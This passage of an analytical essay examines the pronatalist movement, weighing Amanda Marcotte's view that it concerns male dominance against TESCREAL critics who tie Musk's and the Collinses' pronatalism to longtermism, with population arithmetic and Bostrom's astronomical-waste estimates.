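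Simone Collins is harder to interpret. She is an entrepreneur with a master's degree from Cambridge, has run for state office in Pennsylvania, and is at least as visible in the movement as her husband. People who wanted women out of public life would be unlikely to choose her as a spokeswoman. But the Collinses weren't the official organizers, and they appointed themselves spokespeople, largely by courting reporters with eccentric clothes and provocative remarks. Baxter says they also hold traditionalist views on gender, and Hagen told Mosley that Simone would accept dying in childbirth for the sake of a larger family.

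The policies people discussed in Austin were just as mixed. Hagen heard calls for a larger child tax credit, which would help parents whatever their views on gender. She also heard calls to end no-fault divorce. That would make it harder for either spouse to leave a marriage, but especially for a spouse with no income, who would be the wife in the families that Haywood and Yenor recommend.

Marcotte's thesis fits Dolan and Haywood well but many of their guests poorly. Neither group is a reliable guide to pronatalists in general, because Dolan chose the speakers and charged $1,000 for admission. Brown thinks that conservatives who prefer child tax credits to lectures about working women have more institutional power than the anxious men online, though the men get more attention.

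### An alliance of convenience

To explain how such different people came to work together, the law professor Michelle Oberman describes the American movement as an "alliance of convenience" between technologists who hope to boost fertility and far-right religious conservatives who hope for more marriages and larger families. Her article was posted in November 2026, and Legal Theory Blog's *Oberman on the Pronatalist Problem* (2026) reprints the abstract.

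The Collinses' behavior fits this description. Simone shared a stage with Keenan at an event Haywood was paying for. When Hagen asked Malcolm about racists in the movement, he said he would rather have them come to his conference and change their minds there. If the alliance is one of convenience, some members can want male dominance while others merely tolerate it. Women might reasonably object to both positions, but only the wish for male dominance supports the claim that pronatalism is *about* dominance.

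Oberman focuses more on what the alliance does than on its motives. She argues that its members use tech platforms to glorify traditional families and undermine trust in hormonal contraception, and use their influence over the Trump administration to reduce access to it. In her view, the pronatalist agenda has so far been little more than an effort to reduce contraceptive use. She expects this to fail, because coercive policies in countries such as Ceaușescu's Romania never produced a lasting rise in births. If she is right, women will lose some control over when they have children, whatever the technologists intended.

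There was little sign of this in Austin. At a party the Collinses gave the night before the conference, one guest told Malcolm that people needed to eat more meat, wear less polyester and use less hormonal birth control, and he nodded. Hagen heard calls to end abortion and ban pornography but didn't list contraception among the main proposals. Guzzo, the sociologist, told Mosley that religious groups want to outlaw some contraceptives because they believe these cause abortions. At the conference, at least, restricting contraception looked more like a goal of some religious conservatives than one the technologists shared.

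## Is Musk's pronatalism longtermist? Marcotte and the TESCREAL critics compared

Some of the technologists in this alliance want more births so that humanity can have a long future in space, a reason unrelated to marriage or contraception. The journalist Julia Black profiled the Collinses for Insider in November 2022. Malcolm told her that he hoped to help our species become a "diverse, thriving, innovative interplanetary empire" that no single asteroid or disease could wipe out. The couple regard falling birth rates as an existential threat and "tons of kids" as the solution, according to The Conversation's *Pronatalism is the latest Silicon Valley trend*. Longtermists use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Black connected Musk with the same ideas.

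### The argument from future people

A longtermist argument for raising birth rates would go like this:

1. People who live in the far future count as much as people alive now.
2. There could be vastly more of them than of us.
3. So the worst thing that could happen is an event that permanently destroys that future.
4. Low birth rates threaten to do this.
5. So raising birth rates should be one of our top priorities.

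Most people accept a mild version of the first claim. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, points out that hardly anyone could justify paying more for gas to slow climate change without caring about people who aren't yet born. But caring about people who will exist is different from regretting that others never will. If an island sinks in a hundred years, its inhabitants will suffer, whereas someone who is never conceived won't. The third claim implies that missing lives are a loss, which many philosophers reject.

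In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives are at stake. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³ people alive at once. His estimate was much larger for people simulated on computers. If each star could power 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds.

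On these figures, a billion extra births this century would be trivial beside 10²³ lives, and simulated people wouldn't be born at all. To a longtermist, a higher birth rate therefore matters mainly if it improves humanity's chance of surviving long enough to reach other stars.

Bostrom also concluded that surviving matters far more than settling space quickly. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If humanity could use the stars for one billion years, for example, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1 percent of the total, about as much as an extra percentage point of survival would gain. On the same scale, a delay of one century is as bad as a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction, so a dip in population that held up space settlement for a hundred years and then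 reversed would matter very little.

### Could low birth rates destroy the future?

The argument therefore depends on the loss being permanent. Longtermists usually apply this test strictly. Liberal Currents' *Elon Musk's Artificial God* quotes Bostrom, who described disasters that leave survivors as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind." In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres recounts that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario." By that standard, low birth rates would be an existential risk only if they stayed low no matter how few people were left.

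Low fertility would take a very long time to cause extinction. If world population peaked at 9 billion and fertility then stayed at 1.6 children per woman, the population would take about 1,500 years to fall to 10,000. Fertility would also have to stay low everywhere. If 10 million people averaged three children per woman, and their descendants did the same, there would be about 350 million of them after 300 years, compared with 600 million people descended from everyone else. A generation later they would be the majority. Such groups may not last, since children often leave them and birth rates are now falling in nearly every country, but humanity would die out only if every one of these groups failed.

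The Collinses intend to be such an exception. They told Black that if each of their descendants has at least eight children for eleven generations, the family will outnumber everyone now alive. Their arithmetic is right, since 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion, but it assumes that their descendants never have children with each other. More than a billion people in the tenth generation would each need a partner from outside the family. If descendants married each other instead, each couple would have eight children, so the family would grow only fourfold each generation and reach about 8.4 million.

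The calculation also undermines the alarm about low birth rates. If one family could repopulate the planet in about 330 years, low birth rates elsewhere could not cause extinction. The family might not manage this, because children don't keep their great-grandparents' habits, but then it's hard to see why low fertility should last for 1,500 years.

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, gives a better reason for concern in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Like Dean Spears, he worries that a shrinking population will have too few researchers to keep technology advancing, especially because new ideas are getting harder to find. Humanity might then get stuck at a dangerous stage, able to engineer deadly viruses but not to protect itself from them. If the risk of extinction at that stage were, for illustration, 0.1 percent a year, it would add up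 to almost 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. On Bostrom's scale, the delay itself would matter little compared with this danger.

This could make low birth rates an existential risk even if humanity never died out for lack of births. But it falls far short of showing that births should be a top priority. Nobody knows the annual risk, and fewer researchers would also invent fewer weapons. Having more babies is also only one remedy. MacAskill suggests that artificial intelligence might take over research, and he discusses cloning people with "Einstein-level research abilities." He doesn't think anyone should scold people for not having children, and he opposes restricting abortion or contraception. Black noted that MacAskill had never explicitly endorsed pronatalism.

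Musk has less reason than MacAskill to fear a shortage of researchers. According to Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, Musk told the Economist in July 2026 that AI will exceed human intelligence in five years and that humans won't be in charge of the world in ten. If he is right, a child born that month would be ten when humans lost control, so today's birth rate can have almost no effect on who makes the discoveries that decide humanity's future.

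### What Musk seems to believe

There is good evidence that longtermism appeals to Musk. In August 2022 he recommended MacAskill's book on Twitter as "a close match for my philosophy." He has also said that he wants to make life multiplanetary "to maximize the probable lifespan of consciousness" (quoted in Mind Matters' *Why Do Science and Tech Writers Hate Elon Musk?*, 2024). That is a longtermist goal, though he may have other reasons for building rockets.

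Torres had made the case a few months before the book recommendation, in Salon's *Elon Musk, Twitter and the future*. They pointed out that Musk had given millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, and served on its scientific advisory board. They also quoted his remark that if Earth doesn't have enough people, there certainly won't be enough for Mars, which is his most direct link between pronatalism and the far future. This argument is weak, because Musk has said that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million people. Even after three centuries at 1.6 children per woman, that would be one in 600 of the people then alive.

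Torres went further and argued that longtermism explains Musk's actions "better than any of the alternatives." They applied this to his purchase of Twitter, his brain implants and his interest in climate change as well as to Mars. But Musk also sells electric cars, rockets and brain implants, so an ordinary wish for money and influence would explain much of the same behavior. Even people who share the philosophy can suspect him of using it as an excuse. *Musk's Questionable Existential Risk Rhetoric*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an email in which he justified the structure of his pay package by citing the need to settle Mars and so reduce existential risk. The post calls this jarring, given how little he had donated compared with his wealth.

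Musk's ranking of dangers is harder to reconcile with longtermism. He ranks falling birth rates far above AI, even though he puts the chance of annihilation by AI at 20 percent, according to the NPR transcript in the Carolina Population Center's *CPC Director Karen Benjamin Guzzo says most people in the U.S. want*. On Bostrom's scale, lowering that risk from 20 to 19 percent would be worth about 100,000 times as much as avoiding a century's delay. Musk could answer that he is surer of population decline than of annihilation, but people would have many centuries to reverse a decline and could never reverse annihilation.

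He also often speaks about particular nations rather than humanity. In October 2024 he warned that low birth rates would cause "mass extinction of entire nations" (The Irish Times, 2024), and Common Dreams quotes him as saying, "There will be no West if this continues." A country can disappear without reducing humanity's long-term potential, as long as people elsewhere carry on. His Fox News warning in March 2025, however, was about humanity as a whole.

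Torres answers this in their Salon essay by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued in his dissertation that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that rich countries innovate more and have more productive workers, so what happens there affects the future more. A longtermist could therefore worry especially about low birth rates in the West. But by the same reasoning, immigration should help just as much, because people who move to rich countries become more productive there and can start work at once. Musk's defence of visas for skilled foreign workers in December 2024 fits Beckstead's reasoning, but his fear that nations will go extinct doesn't, since a country that replaces its missing engineers with immigrants loses no innovation.

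Black's reporting suggests another motive. Someone who had worked closely with Musk told her that Musk thinks wealth is directly linked to IQ and that he urged "all the rich men he knew" to have as many children as possible. Black compared this with Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that advanced society might decline if intelligent people had too few children. But Bostrom added that natural selection works so slowly that other developments would make the question moot, so he gave Musk no reason to make it a priority. Musk may have taken the worry from longtermists, or from the comedy film *Idiocracy*, which he has also posted about.

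Musk probably cares about the far future and believes that low birth rates endanger it. But longtermism doesn't imply that low birth rates matter as much as he thinks, and someone could share his concern about whose children are born without being a longtermist.

### What Marcotte and the TESCREAL critics each notice

Torres, Gebru, Black and others link Musk's pronatalism to longtermism, but Marcotte doesn't. Her April 2025 Salon column on Musk doesn't mention longtermism, effective altruism, Mars or AI, and her February 2026 column on bad fathers doesn't mention longtermism. Many of the people she criticizes don't talk about the far future. In *AOC exposes MAGA’s motherhood hypocrisy*, Marcotte (2026) quotes Lara Trump's warning that "we're going to be in a pickle" without more babies, and Donald Trump calling himself the "fertilization president."

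Marcotte and the TESCREAL critics look for different things even in the same events. Musk wanted one of the mothers to have a caesarean because he believed that vaginal birth limits a baby's brain size. Marcotte sees this as another example of how strangely and controllingly he treats women, while a critic of TESCREAL would notice the preoccupation with intelligence. Marcotte also quotes Musk's wish for a "legion" of children but leaves out the rest of his phrase, "before the apocalypse," which is the part that would interest Torres. She mentions his comparison of people to non-player characters in video games as a sign that he treats them badly. Torres connects his talk of simulations with Bostrom's philosophy.

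Marcotte mostly judges pronatalists by how they behave and what their allies excuse, while Gebru and Torres rely more on intellectual history. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, their 2024 paper mainly about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence, traces the seven ideologies back to twentieth-century eugenics. One link is Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Eugenics is central to their account. Marcotte writes mainly about men's power over women, though she also accuses the movement of trying to make America whiter.

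In *No Shame*, Watters applies Gebru and Torres's history to Musk. She argues that critics have paid too little attention to how the eugenic beliefs behind his pronatalism are intertwined with his interest in AI, and to how common such beliefs have become in the tech industry. The Collinses' embryo screening fits this account well. But an idea's history can't show why someone holds it now, and the account explains little about Haywood, whose wish to keep women out of careers doesn't depend on a theory about posthumans. Marcotte explains Haywood better, the TESCREAL critics explain the Collinses better, and Musk partly fits both accounts.

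### Is TESCREAL one movement?

Brennan objects that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven ideas as if they accepted all of them. Gebru and Torres count both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen as TESCREALists. Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Andreessen, an investor, thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Brennan grants that the two men share some assumptions, for example that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars, but compares this to Republicans and Democrats both believing in elections, which explains why they can argue with each other but not what they will decide to do.

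Gebru and Torres answer that they are describing a family of ideologies with a common history and many of the same members. On this view, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both want a posthuman future but disagree about how to reach it. This is a reasonable defence of using the label to understand Silicon Valley's arguments about AI, but it works less well for birth rates. MacAskill and the Collinses both worry about depopulation, but MacAskill discusses it as one of several causes of stagnation, while the Collinses have built their public lives around it. A parent who screens embryos may also be a transhumanist who has never thought about the distant future.

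The overlap is real, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, has given money to the Collinses' organization, Pronatalist.org. After the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading donor to effective altruism, Simone texted Black that their "more conservative, pronatalist" faction was now "100X more likely" to become dominant in the movement. Her text shows that they wanted pronatalists to gain influence in the movement, but also that pronatalists did not lead it at the time.

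Torres might reply that public statements hide how far the agreement goes. Torres's Salon article *Selling longtermism* (2022) describes effective altruists discussing among themselves how to avoid putting people off the longtermist brand. Brennan answers that every social movement tries not to alienate people needlessly. This caution makes it harder to know what longtermists think, but it isn't evidence that they privately want a campaign for more births.

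Marcotte and Torres also differ about what should happen instead. Torres has called for "lower birthrates, not higher," as part of a society with less growth and more humility towards nature. Brennan complains that Torres gives few details of that society or how to reach it. Rejecting longtermism doesn't commit anyone to lower birthrates, since a person can doubt that trillions of unborn people should guide policy and still want larger families. Marcotte's objection to male dominance doesn't imply any particular birth rate. If women with secure jobs, affordable health care and helpful partners chose to have more children, she would have no reason to object.
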